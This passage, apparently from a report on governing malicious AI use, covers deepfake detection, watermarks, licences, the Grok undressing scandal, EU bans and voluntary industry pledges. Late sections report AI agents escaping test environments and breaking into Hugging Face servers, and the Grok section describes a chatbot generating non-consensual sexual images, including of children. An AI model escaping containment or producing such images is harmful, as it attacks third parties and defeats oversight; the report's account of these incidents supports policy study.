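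A detector's owner can also choose how readily it flags videos. When the winning model was set to catch only a tenth of the fakes among internet clips, 98% of the clips it flagged were fake. When it was set to catch nine tenths, only 54% were. On a large platform, even the cautious setting would have the same problem as OpenAI's GPT-2 detector, but worse, because Dolhansky and colleagues think that fewer than one video in a million may be a deepfake. If half of the internet clips were fake, the cautious setting wrongly flagged about one genuine video in 500. At that rate, a platform that received ten million genuine videos and ten fakes a day would catch one fake and wrongly flag 20,000 genuine videos. Such a detector is useful to an investigator who already doubts a particular video, which is one of the uses the researchers had in mind, but it can't police a platform by itself.

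Detectors have improved since 2020, but so have the fakes. *DF26* (2026) reports that two leading detectors scored 94.3 and 92.3 out of 100 on an established collection of deepfakes, but 49.8 and 63.1 on a collection made with newer generators, where the first did no better than guessing. Detectors also do worse on the fakes people share than on laboratory fakes. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) reports that no commercial system reached 90% accuracy on deepfakes that circulated on social media in 2024.

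Some of this shortfall comes from poor tuning. In the same test, three open-source detectors had scored between 61% and 69%, against 82% for the best commercial product. *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection* (Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung, 2025) reports that adjusting the training settings of one of the simple methods raised its score to 81%. Free detectors can therefore nearly match the best commercial one, which helps small newspapers and charities. But both are still wrong about nearly one item in five, and victims who want a picture taken down seldom need a detector because they already know it is fake.

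### Provenance records and watermarks

Software that generates a picture can label it as AI-made at the time, so that nobody has to guess later. It can do this in two ways.

A provenance record is signed data attached to an image file. The camera or image generator records which tool made the picture and when, computes a short digital fingerprint of the picture, and signs both with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If somebody alters the picture, the fingerprint no longer matches, so records are hard to forge. They are very easy to lose, though, because a screenshot is a new file with no record and many platforms discard attached data when they compress an upload.

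To add an invisible watermark, an image generator slightly changes many pixels in a pattern that people can't see but a detector with the right key can find. Because the pattern runs through the whole picture, it can survive cropping and compression. A determined person can still weaken it, for example by having another model redraw the picture. A company's detector generally finds only that company's watermark, and people who run an open-weight model themselves can leave out the step that adds one.

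Large companies have adopted both provenance records and watermarks. Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others founded the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity in 2021 to write a common standard for provenance records. Google, OpenAI, Meta and Amazon joined its steering committee in 2024. OpenAI attaches these records to the images its models make, and Google has added its SynthID watermark to AI-made images since 2023. In an accord about deepfakes in the 2024 elections, several of these companies also promised to work on labels.

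A content label helps only if the platform shows it to viewers. In October 2025 *The Washington Post* uploaded an AI-made video with a provenance record to eight large platforms. Although the companies had adopted the provenance standard, only YouTube gave viewers any sign that the video was artificial, and it put the notice in the description, where few people would look.

Labels are more useful to honest people, such as a newspaper that attaches a record to show that a photograph came from its own camera. But the absence of a record proves nothing as long as free tools make pictures without one. A label also doesn't undo the humiliation of a fake nude. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission vice-president responsible for technology, said that "being transparent about it" was "not nearly enough".

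### Licences that forbid harmful uses

A use-restricting licence lets people copy, change and share a model but bans certain uses, such as harassing people or exploiting children. Ordinary open-source licences allow any use. Use-restricting licences usually require anyone who shares a modified version to pass on the same restrictions. Someone who breaks them loses permission to use the model, and the developer could in principle sue.

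The best-known licences that restrict harmful uses are the Responsible AI Licences, or RAIL. Stable Diffusion, an image generator that anyone could download from August 2022, had one, and *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses* (2024) found that text-to-image models had become the most common type with such a licence. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (2025) later found RAIL licences on 12.1% of the models on Hugging Face and open-source licences on 61.5%. The number of models is a rough guide to influence, since many have hardly any users. By downloads, RAIL licences came fourth in the 2024 study, behind three common types that don't restrict harmful uses in this way.

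There seems to be no public case of a developer suing someone for using a model in a way its licence forbids. The developer usually can't see what people do with a downloaded model, and has little to gain from suing a stranger who uses a false name. The person shown in a deepfake isn't a party to the licence, so she probably can't enforce it. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* argues that developers still lack good ways to find out whether users follow licence terms.

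A licence that restricts use does little to stop people who already ignore the law, and they can switch to a model without such restrictions. Qwen, a prominent family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, has ordinary open-source licences. In 2026 at least two "nudifier" websites, which digitally undress people in uploaded photographs, were sending pictures to a model they labelled as Qwen. A restrictive licence may have more effect on a company with a legal department, which will avoid an obvious breach, or on a hosting site that wants a reason to remove something.

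### Developers who felt little responsibility

Widder and colleagues interviewed eleven developers, moderators, users and others from one open-source face-swapping project about how they think about misuse of the software. They chose the project because it was unusually willing to talk about ethics. Its leaders had published a statement against non-consensual and illegal uses, and discussing pornography on its chat server led to a ban. A rival project linked to a pornography site, so the interviewees were probably more careful than many others doing similar work.

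The project's leaders still felt that they could do little about misuse, and the licence was one of their main reasons. They had chosen the GNU General Public License, which comes from a movement whose founders insist on "Freedom 0", the right to run a program for any purpose. The leaders regretted that they couldn't control what users did, but believed that the licence made this impossible to change. A moderator said that giving up open source would "kill the project".

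They had also considered a watermark and a filter to block pornographic content, but many participants saw no point in adding restrictions that anyone could delete from the code. One leader feared a filter would make matters worse, because users would move to a copy of the software whose owners had no ethical rules.

Other participants thought that deepfakes would spread regardless of what they themselves did. "This genie's out of the bottle," said one. Shevlane and Dafoe had warned researchers against this kind of argument. Others compared the software to paint, arguing that nobody blames a paint manufacturer for an offensive picture. Some hoped that more deepfakes would teach people to distrust video, as Hugh Zhang had hoped GPT-2 would do for writing. That distrust might protect people from false news, but it doesn't help a woman shown in a pornographic video that nobody believes is real.

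One participant gave a good reply to the argument about filters. He said that most people who want to make abusive pornography aren't interested in how the software works, so restrictions would stop many of them even though skilled programmers could remove the restrictions. The best objection is the leader's fear about copies, and whether he was right depends on how easily ordinary users would have found the unrestricted version.

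The leaders refused to answer questions about making pornography and banned people who asked. But one of them admitted that he sometimes learned about pornographic uses from crash reports and overlooked them because the reports helped him improve the software.

Outside pressure had made a clear difference. Google had removed the project from its search results, and GitHub, which hosts its code, had put it behind a login page. A project leader said the public statement was a response to these measures, and that GitHub had required a code of conduct before it would remove the login page. Eleven interviews from one project can't show how common this is, but in this case pressure from companies the project depended on led developers who thought they could do nothing to adopt a written rule.

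### A commitment on child abuse, and 35,000 models of real people

In April 2024 ten AI companies signed the "Safety by Design" commitments, organised by the child-protection charity Thorn and the non-profit All Tech Is Human. The signatories included Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic, Stability AI and Civitai, a website where people share image models. They agreed to keep sexual images of children out of their training data, to test whether their models could produce such images before releasing them, and to keep looking for abuse afterwards. A few months earlier, a Stanford researcher had reported that a public dataset used to train Stable Diffusion contained images of child abuse.

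These commitments are more specific than most AI principles, and a company can check its own data and models against them, but outsiders mostly have to rely on what the companies report. The commitments also don't bind people who already have an older model on their computers. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes images of child abuse, counted 3,440 AI-made videos of such abuse in 2025, up from 13 in 2024. Video generators improved a great deal that year, so the commitments may still have had some effect, but they didn't contain the problem.

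The commitments also covered only children. A year later, the Oxford study *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2025) found almost 35,000 downloadable models made to imitate particular people, mostly on Civitai. Such a model is typically a small file, trained on pictures of one person, that is used with a general image generator. People had downloaded these models nearly 15 million times since November 2022. Of the more than 2,000 that the researchers examined in detail, 96% imitated women, from celebrities to Instagram users with few followers. The descriptions of many models suggested that their makers intended them for sexual images.

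The download count doesn't measure how many abusive images people made, since one person may download a model and never use it while another uses it to make thousands of pictures. Hawkins and colleagues think they found only a fraction of the total. Civitai's terms appeared to forbid such content, and Stable Diffusion, one of the two generators that the 2,000 models worked with, had a licence that prohibited harassment. But neither stopped people from publishing thousands of such models under the names of the people they imitated. Civitai could also have fully kept its promise about children while hosting nearly all of these models.

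In May 2025 Civitai banned models and images of real people, though people who had already downloaded the models kept them. It cited the EU's AI Act and the Take It Down Act, a new American law against publishing intimate images, real or AI-made, without consent. Payment companies had also been pressing it over its content. The ban was therefore a response to legal and financial pressure, rather than to the commitment on a closely related subject that Civitai had signed more than a year earlier.

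### The Grok scandal

Grok, the chatbot built into Elon Musk's social network X, is made by his company xAI, which was not among the ten signatories. In late December 2025, large numbers of users began asking Grok to undress people in photographs. A user could reply to a stranger's picture with a short request, and Grok would post the altered version publicly. The open-source developers' excuses did not apply to xAI, because it ran the model on its own computers and could have seen and refused any request.

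AI Forensics, a research group, analysed a sample of about 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. According to Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok*, 53% of the images with people in them showed someone in "minimal attire". Of these people, 81% appeared to be women and 2% to be 18 or younger. A Google model judged the ages, so the 2% is approximate, and some people in minimal attire may have asked for their own pictures. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, writes that Grok produced at least 23,000 sexual images of children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated this figure from a sample.

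X had done little to assess the danger from Grok. EU law requires the largest platforms to assess the risks of their services every year, but Vergnolle found that none of X's three reports had assessed Grok. One of them rated the spread of child abuse images on X a "low risk item". She also cites press reports that Grok's safety team consisted of two or three people for most of 2025.

Musk at first answered some complaints with laughing emojis, according to UNN's *European Commission and UK demand explanations from X over AI-generated sexualized images*, which relays a Reuters report. On 5 January 2026 Ofcom, the British media regulator, demanded an explanation from X by 9 January. The European Commission ordered X to keep its internal documents about Grok until the end of the year, according to The Decoder's *UK regulator investigates X over Grok AI's role in generating sexualized deepfakes*.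 Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok. On 12 January Ofcom opened a formal investigation, under which it can fine X up to 10% of its worldwide revenue and, in the worst cases, ask a court to have the site blocked, according to *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes* (Mann, 2026).

Under pressure, X limited Grok's image tool on its platform to paying customers on 9 January, which Musk's critics said merely put a price on the abuse. A few days later it announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people into revealing clothes such as bikinis, even for paying customers. Reuters reporters who tried Grok after the announcement still obtained sexualised pictures in most of their attempts, even when they told it that the people in the photographs had not agreed.

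The timing suggests that governments were the main cause of the change. X had ignored or mocked complaints from users and journalists, but it acted within days of the first official demands. No regulator had yet reached a decision, so X was responding to the threat of penalties. Apple may also have influenced X. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), which maps the technologies behind such images, cites an NBC News report of a letter saying that Apple had threatened to remove Grok from its App Store. Apple's threat was private, so outsiders can't easily judge its effect.

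There is little sign that pressure or pledges from other AI developers influenced xAI, but their practices affected it indirectly. A lawsuit accuses xAI of failing to use "industry-standard guardrails", a charge that makes sense only because other companies had built such guardrails.

The official investigations have gone slowly. Ofcom was still publishing updates on its Grok inquiry in October 2026, nine months after opening it. The Commission opened formal proceedings in late January and had not announced an outcome by early December. The Irish data protection regulator is also investigating. Vergnolle sees the Commission's case as a test of whether Europe can enforce its existing laws, because child abuse images are the most clearly illegal content.

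### The EU ban

While the investigations continued, the EU banned AI systems that make intimate images of real people without their consent, or sexual images of children. The ban began to apply on 2 December 2026. National authorities and the Commission's AI Office enforce it, and fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains the scope of the ban. A company may not offer a system that it intends for such images, or a general image generator that foreseeably and repeatedly produces them, unless the generator has reasonable safeguards. Grok would probably have fallen under the rule on general generators in early January. The ban also forbids using any system to make such images on purpose. It covers realistic pictures of identifiable people, so it leaves out cartoons,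 nude pictures of nobody in particular, and apps that show how clothes would look on a customer.

Under the preamble, safeguards are judged partly by whether they match the "state-of-the-art" and take account of people getting round them "without significant technical modification". It mentions refusal training, filters and monitoring, which careful developers already use, so their practices have become a standard for companies that lack them. This test also seems inconsistent with the argument that a filter is pointless if a good programmer can remove it. A face-swapping project might comply by including a filter that ordinary users can't bypass, though the regulation allows for differences between open-source releases and services that a company runs itself. The regulation will be harder to enforce against a few volunteers using false names.

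The EU's ban on AI nudifiers had a small effect on its first day. Mantzarlis and Shultz (2026) found in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* that people in Germany and Italy could still reach nine of the ten most-visited nudifier sites. These sites had received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October. To avoid harming anyone, the reporters tested ten sites with a realistic picture of a nonexistent woman or man. None rejected the picture because of its content, eight began to undress the figure without payment, and six showed a nude result for free.

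The test doesn't prove that the sites would do the same to a real person, though a site that only asks users to tick a consent box has no obvious way to tell whether the person in a picture is real. Mantzarlis and Shultz suggest that regulators either see how the sites process pictures or test them with donated photographs of real people.

A first-day check is weak evidence of how well the ban will work after a year, but it does show where regulators can apply pressure. The sites depended on mainstream companies such as Cloudflare and Google, and the reporters found advertisements on Meta for the platform behind one of them. The European Commission has asked Google, Apple and Meta what they are doing to keep such apps off their services, according to its *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*. Pressure from Google and GitHub had changed the open-source project's behaviour years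 earlier. Such pressure can make the tools harder for a schoolboy to find, but it won't stop someone who already has a model on his own computer.

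## How have the meetings changed since 2019?

Developers of deepfake tools mostly responded to outside pressure, and the Future of Life Institute, the best-known organiser of the beneficial-AI meetings, has also come to rely on such pressure. In 2017 it invited the heads of the leading laboratories to Asilomar and looked for wording that nearly everyone there could accept. Since 2023 it has mainly tried to win over the public and lawmakers. Other organisers still invite the laboratories, and in December 2026 several of the largest laboratories helped to launch a new set of principles at Buckingham Palace.

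### The 2023 pause letter

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the institute published an open letter calling on all laboratories to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months and to spend the time making AI safer and easier to understand. *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI*, an AFP report in Dawn, puts the number of signatures at more than 30,000. *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) gives over 50,000 in less than two months. The lower figure may leave out signatures the institute had not checked.

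The pause letter was much more demanding than the Asilomar principles, because it asked a few companies to stop something they were already doing. In that respect it resembled the biologists' letter of 1974. Everybody observed the biologists' pause, but no laboratory announced one in 2023, and Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, launched xAI later that year.

Struckman and Kupiec, two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, emailed 143 early signatories to find out what they had meant by signing the letter. They received contributions from 37 and spoke to 21 of those 37. Almost none had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and a large majority did not expect the apocalyptic outcomes that parts of the letter described. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi, who signed, "disagreed with almost every line", and one anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter.

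They signed because they thought development was moving too fast and wanted to say so publicly. Some were addressing the developers. Peter Reiner, a professor of psychiatry, thought the letter gave "some cover to companies for being cautious", since a manager who wanted to delay a product could point to it. Others doubted that companies would listen and hoped to alarm regulators or the public. The signatories' worries included misuse by "bad actors", job losses and the concentration of power.

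The study was coursework and had not been peer-reviewed, and about three quarters of the people contacted did not reply. Signatories who fully agreed may have felt less need to explain themselves. Still, the study shows that we can't treat the number of signatures as the number of people who wanted or expected a pause.

Many of the signatories got the attention they wanted. Newspapers covered the letter heavily, and that November the British government held a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. But ChatGPT had come out four months before the letter and already had a huge audience, so governments would probably have taken up the subject anyway.

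### From a pause to a prohibition

In October 2025 the institute launched a one-sentence statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, which it defined as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The ban would last until there was "strong public buy-in" and a broad scientific consensus that superintelligence could be developed safely. The press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), lists signatories as different as the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon and Prince Harry, but not the head of any large laboratory.

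At Asilomar, participants had agreed only that people should develop superintelligence for the benefit of all humanity. That wording implied that someone would build it, and people trying to do so could sign, whereas the 2025 statement called on them to stop.

The institute also published a poll in which 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agreed it was safe and controllable. Only 5% supported the current unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said this meant 95% of Americans did not want a race to superintelligence. The poll doesn't show that, since someone can want more regulation, or have no opinion, without opposing superintelligence. The 64% is the better measure of support for the statement.

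Bengio said he had signed partly because of malicious use. He wanted scientists to work out how to design systems that cannot harm people "whether through misalignment or malicious use". A ban on superintelligence could help with this in the long run, but it would not affect the models that fraudsters and hackers already have.

### New Orleans and Washington

From 26 to 28 January 2026 the institute brought together about 90 people in a New Orleans hotel, including church leaders, conservative academics, trade unionists and progressive campaigners. *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (Institute for Family Studies, 2026), which reproduces the start of an article in The Verge, reports that they did not know who else was coming until they walked into the room.

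The institute deliberately excluded the AI industry. Emilia Javorsky, who runs its programme on possible futures, said that corporate influence had dominated earlier discussions, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Progressive activists and MAGA figures met in secret over AI fears*. The guest list was nearly the reverse of Asilomar's, where laboratory heads attended but several prominent critics of the industry did not.

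The participants ratified a declaration of 33 principles, which the institute published in March. Its endorsers included the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Congress of Christian Leaders. The website of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) shows about 40 organisations, none of them a large AI laboratory. Some people connected to the Asilomar meeting also endorsed the declaration, including Bengio, Stuart Russell and Meredith Whittaker, who had been on the guest list.

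Parts of the Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) come almost word for word from the Asilomar principles. Both documents call for humans to choose "how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems". Both also call for it to be possible to find out why an AI system caused harm, and the declaration adds "as well as who is responsible". The two differ most on the laboratories' most ambitious projects. The Asilomar principles called for strict controls on systems designed to copy or improve themselves without limit, while the declaration says nobody should design a system that can copy itself or improve itself autonomously. The declaration also calls for criminal penalties for executives responsible for catastrophic harm, and says AI companies should not have undue influence over the rules that govern them.

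Few of the 33 principles are about malicious use, and neither "misuse" nor "malicious" appears in the text. The supporters were mainly worried about what companies do to their own customers, such as making children emotionally dependent on a chatbot. A few principles could still make misuse harder. If developers had to pay for harm caused by inadequate safety controls, a company selling a voice-cloning tool would have a financial reason to check who was using it. But that would require a law, and the declaration is not binding.

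The institute set out to win voters. It announced an advertising campaign of up to $8 million in five states and a poll in which 83% of respondents agreed that humanity must remain in control of AI, as Hardin (2026) reports in *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition*. Few people would probably oppose that principle, so a better test of support would have been to ask whether respondents would accept trade-offs to uphold it, such as slower medical research or a smaller lead over China.

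On 15 September the institute held a one-day Pro-Human Assembly in Washington. The programme included senators and representatives from both parties, Bannon, union presidents and the economist Daron Acemoğlu. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, called for a ban on AI too powerful for humans to control. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted a pause on advanced AI until a new federal regulator was working, according to Common Dreams' *'End the AI Arms Race,' Casar Says at Pro-Human Assembly* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan instead promoted a modest bill she wrote with a Republican.

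Some AI industry researchers attended this time, according to The New Republic's *What Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon Have in Common*, but the speakers treated the companies mainly as opponents. Sanders told their chief executives to stop pouring money into political campaigns. Leading the Future, an industry-funded group, had spent millions to defeat Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had promoted state AI laws and was running for Congress. According to the article, it was unclear how the enthusiasm in the room would lead to action.

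Success for the institute now means winning votes. After the Senate elections in November, its head of US policy issued a statement titled "The pro-human movement is winning" (Kleinman, 2026). Even if he is right, a favourable Senate is several steps away from a law, and further from a change in what developers do.

### Scientists' dialogues across borders

Some scientists have worked across borders instead, because campaigning in Iowa and Maine can't restrain a laboratory in Beijing. The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together senior researchers from China and the West. Their conveners include Bengio, Russell and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao. The first took place in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, an English country house, shortly before the Bletchley summit.

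At the second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, the participants agreed on red lines that no AI system should cross. One, concerning misuse, was that no system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction. Another ruled out systems that could carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on their own. The others ruled out systems that copy or improve themselves without human approval, seek power, or deceive their makers. At a third meeting, in Venice that September, the scientists asked governments to prepare jointly for AI emergencies and to fund research on verification, meaning ways for one country to check that another is keeping an agreement.

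These are clearer than most principles, and it matters that Chinese and Western scientists agreed on them, because people on each side often argue that restraint is pointless if the other won't join in. But most participants were academics, who could not commit a company or a government. Anthropic had already published rules in September 2023 tying stronger protections to dangerous capabilities, so laboratories did not get the idea from Beijing. There seems to be no public case of a laboratory changing a practice because of the dialogues.

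Developers took a larger part in a conference in Singapore in April 2025. More than 100 people from 11 countries attended, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and leading Chinese institutions. Their *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists research problems in three areas: assessing how dangerous a system is, building systems that people can trust, and monitoring and controlling systems in use.

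Tegmark helped convene the Singapore conference nine months before the institute excluded the industry from its New Orleans meeting. He evidently still thought that rivals could agree on research, which companies can share without giving up a product. The Puerto Rico letter of 2015 had been easy to sign for the same reason. Like that letter, the agreement the laboratories reached in Singapore covered what to study, but not what to do if the studies showed that a model was too dangerous to sell.

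### Letters from staff and experts

In July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of AI companies signed a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, asking for an option to slow down, according to the Future of Life Institute's newsletter. Unlike most people at the Washington assembly, the signatories worked for the companies they were trying to influence. But their task was harder than that of the Google employees who asked their managers to drop a single contract in 2018, because a company that slows down alone may fall behind.

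Two months later the chief executives of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI all came out in favour of slowing down. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a title very close to that of the staff letter, so the employees may have influenced their managers. A strong rival explanation is that the executives were responding to a series of earlier incidents, reported in The National's *'Pro-human' or 'sick conspiracy'?* (2026), in which AI models had escaped from their test environments and broken into other organisations' systems.

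Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, distrusted the executives' motives. He pointed out that the telephone company AT&T had sought regulation in 1913 and gained a monopoly that lasted 70 years. Mark MacCarthy, who has studied competition policy for decades, thought the comparison inaccurate and wanted mandatory safety tests, including for cyber risks and for help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. Chilson's suspicion is a reason to look at who would pay for a rule. A costly test could drive out small companies, but one that applied only to the most powerful models would mostly affect the companies asking for it.

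The escapes also prompted a letter from 463 AI experts in 34 countries, published in October. The signatories wanted organisations to air-gap AI models with strong hacking abilities by default, cutting them off from the internet and other outside networks until experts had standardised safer ways of connecting them. They also wanted an international body to set those standards and record failures, and a duty to report serious incidents, which would eventually become public. Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed, according to dpa-AFX.

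This letter's signatories were responding to cases like the one in July, rather than to misuse by people. In that case, more than 1,000 OpenAI agents got out of their test environments and compromised servers at the AI company Hugging Face. An air gap during testing keeps a model from attacking strangers, but it doesn't stop a customer from using the released version to attack them. The two problems are connected mainly because they involve the same hacking ability. The proposed register might help with both if a break-in during a test revealed a weakness that criminals could also use.

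Compliance with the proposal is easier to check than compliance with most of the texts in this history, because an inspector can see whether a test computer has a network connection. Applying it to the products companies sell would be far more expensive, since a programming assistant that can't reach the internet is much less useful. No laboratory appears to have publicly credited the letter with a change in its testing.

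### The Dumfries House Principles

In September 2026 King Charles invited about 60 people, mostly from the technology industry, to Dumfries House in Scotland and asked them whether they could agree on principles for AI. The guests included Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia. The Ditchley Foundation, a charity, then held confidential talks with the participants and published the resulting principles on 4 December. According to the foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026), contributors came from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon, government, universities and civil society.

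There are ten principles, which ABP Live's *Britain’s King Charles celebrates new set of ‘Humane Principles for AI’* summarises roughly as follows:

1. AI is an essential engine of human progress.
2. Prudence is common sense when developing the most advanced AI.
3. AI must serve people and the environment.
4. Those who have power must accept responsibility and be accountable.
5. Humans must remain accountable where the stakes are highest.
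6. The principles apply to the physical world as well as the digital one.
7. AI should be safe, honest and transparent by design.
8. People should share the benefits and burdens of AI fairly.
9. AI should create more opportunities for fulfilling work.
10. AI should improve access to education, especially for young and disadvantaged people.

The full text has more detail on misuse than these headings suggest. According to Eastern Eye's *King Charles joins tech giants to set out principles for human-centred AI*, it calls for rigorous testing before release and for international agreement on "red lines", particularly where AI could help people develop biological weapons. The scientists in Beijing had proposed a similar red line in 2024, but this time the companies whose models might cross it helped draft the text.

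The Dumfries House principles were negotiated much more privately than those of Asilomar. The organisers of the 2017 Asilomar conference also kept discussions confidential, but they published their drafting process and the 90% agreement required for each principle. There is no public account of who proposed what at Dumfries House, or of how much agreement a principle needed. The King said there had been robust disagreements, but not what they were about, so outsiders can't tell whether a company weakened the wording. Secrecy may have made it easier for competitors to agree, and the text came out within three months.

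The Dumfries House Principles are worded more firmly on weapons than Asilomar's, which opposed only an arms race. They say humans must keep responsibility for decisions about killing, criminal convictions and access to healthcare. But humans can keep responsibility without making each decision. If an officer launches a drone that picks its own targets, an army can still hold him responsible for the deaths. The 2018 Stockholm pledge had ruled out such drones. Sam Altman has said that OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon already kept humans responsible, so his company could probably accept the new principle without changing anything.

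Neither set of principles has any means of enforcement. The Dumfries House text is non-binding, and the foundation says it does not aim to prescribe a regulatory system. Demis Hassabis, who had also been at Asilomar, praised the initiative because it "looks beyond regulation" to questions about human values, according to The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026). Far fewer people took part in the Dumfries House talks than signed the Asilomar principles, but some of the participants held senior posts at companies that decide what the most powerful models will do.

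Their support was still rather vague. George Osborne, who represents OpenAI to governments, said that the company welcomed the principles, which falls short of a commitment to follow them. John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, said it was up to engineers to turn them into responsible practice. Only days after the launch, nobody could know whether engineers would do so, and it will be hard to tell even later because the leading companies already tested their models before release.

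The principles may have more effect if governments use them. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants world leaders to approve a global agreement on AI at the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027, according to ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026). The principles would be a convenient starting point because the companies have already welcomed them, but a weak one if negotiators treated them as the most they could ask for.

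### Did campaigning cost the movement its influence?

A critic could argue that the Future of Life Institute gave up its most valuable asset, its access to the people in charge. Such access was one of Belfield's conditions for persuasion, and the institute had it in 2017. It later asked the laboratories to stop what they were doing and held a meeting without them. AFP reported that major figures in Silicon Valley and the White House now accuse the institute of "doomerism" that would slow innovation and help China. An engineer who shares the institute's worries may find it harder to cite its work to a manager who sees it as a political opponent.

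Javorsky's complaint about corporate influence suggests the reply that access to the laboratories had achieved too little to be worth protecting. Some evidence supports this. The Asilomar principles included one against cutting corners on safety in a race, but the companies whose leaders attended went on to race one another. Hassabis signed the 2018 pledge, but Google later dropped its limits on weapons. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's chief executive, describes its new movement as "an immune response" to the race to replace humans.

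The claim that campaigning drove the laboratories away also fits the dates poorly. Their researchers went to Singapore two years after the pause letter, and three chief executives called for slower development in the same week as the Washington assembly. Commercial competition better explains most of the distance between the institute and the companies, since it would have made a pause expensive whoever asked for one.

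The laboratories seem to decide whether to cooperate mainly by what they are asked to do. They took part when the result was a list of research problems or a set of general principles, but none paused when asked to in 2023. Organisers who want the laboratories to attend will therefore be tempted to ask for little, as the drafters at Asilomar did. They can ask for much more if they leave the laboratories out, but then they need a government to make the laboratories comply.

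## Have companies kept the promises they signed since 2023?

Governments have mostly preferred to ask AI companies for promises. Since July 2023, the companies have signed five prominent texts that cover malicious use, among other topics. All five are voluntary, and no law requires the companies to keep them.

- The White House commitments (2023). Seven companies signed in July, eight more in September and Apple a year later. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, list eight commitments. The companies promised to have staff and outsiders attack their models to see, for example, whether they could help with weapons or hacking. They also promised to share information about attempts to get round safeguards, protect their models' weights (the trained parameters) from theft, reward outsiders who report flaws, and help people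 recognise AI-made sound and pictures.
- The Munich accord on deceptive AI in elections (February 2024). Twenty companies, including TikTok and X, agreed to work against convincing fakes of candidates and election officials, and against AI-made content that misleads people about when, where or how to vote.
- The Seoul frontier safety commitments (May 2024). Sixteen companies agreed to assess their most advanced models for harm, including foreseeable misuse, and to decide at what point a risk would become "intolerable". They would not develop or release a model if they could not reduce its risks below that point, according to The Logic's *AI safety institutes form network*. They also promised to publish frameworks explaining all this by the next summit, in February 2025.
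- The White House Accord on Super Intelligence (29 September 2026). Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia agreed to four layers of control, which IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes. Each company would monitor its models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical threats, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an outside auditor, and put a committee of its board in charge.
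- The Paris call (9 November 2026). Companies and governments agreed to build a common way of evaluating models, with particular attention to malicious use in hacking and in nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026), developers also promised to let qualified outsiders evaluate their models and to have ways of shutting them down. Executives from seven companies took part in the meeting, but ten companies signed.

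The two 2026 texts name a narrower set of misuses than the earlier ones. Neither mentions fraud or fake sexual images, which are far more common than attacks with biological weapons. The omission may be partly because governments had begun to legislate against such images, but no comparable law requires a company to check whether its voice-cloning model is useful to fraudsters.

OpenAI and Anthropic are the only companies that signed both 2026 texts. Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed only the Accord. Microsoft's chief executive attended the White House meeting without signing the Accord, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, but Microsoft signed the Paris call. Mistral, Cohere, Hugging Face and four smaller companies named in NTV's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketlerinden yapay zeka adımı. Güvenlik bildirimi imzalandı*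 (2026) also signed the Paris call. The US and Chinese governments did not join it, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

The Paris promise about shutting models down is hard for some signatories to keep. OpenAI can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but Mistral and Black Forest Labs, which makes image generators, have published open-weight models, and they can't switch off copies that other people have downloaded.

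Critics soon described the Paris call as weak. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, thought it lacked means of enforcement (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*). The French presidency gave neither a timetable nor penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against the text but that it would never work without regulators to follow it up, "because it hasn’t worked before" (*Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*). It is too early to test his prediction on the promises of 2026, but researchers have checked whether companies kept their earlier ones.

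### Half marks for the White House commitments

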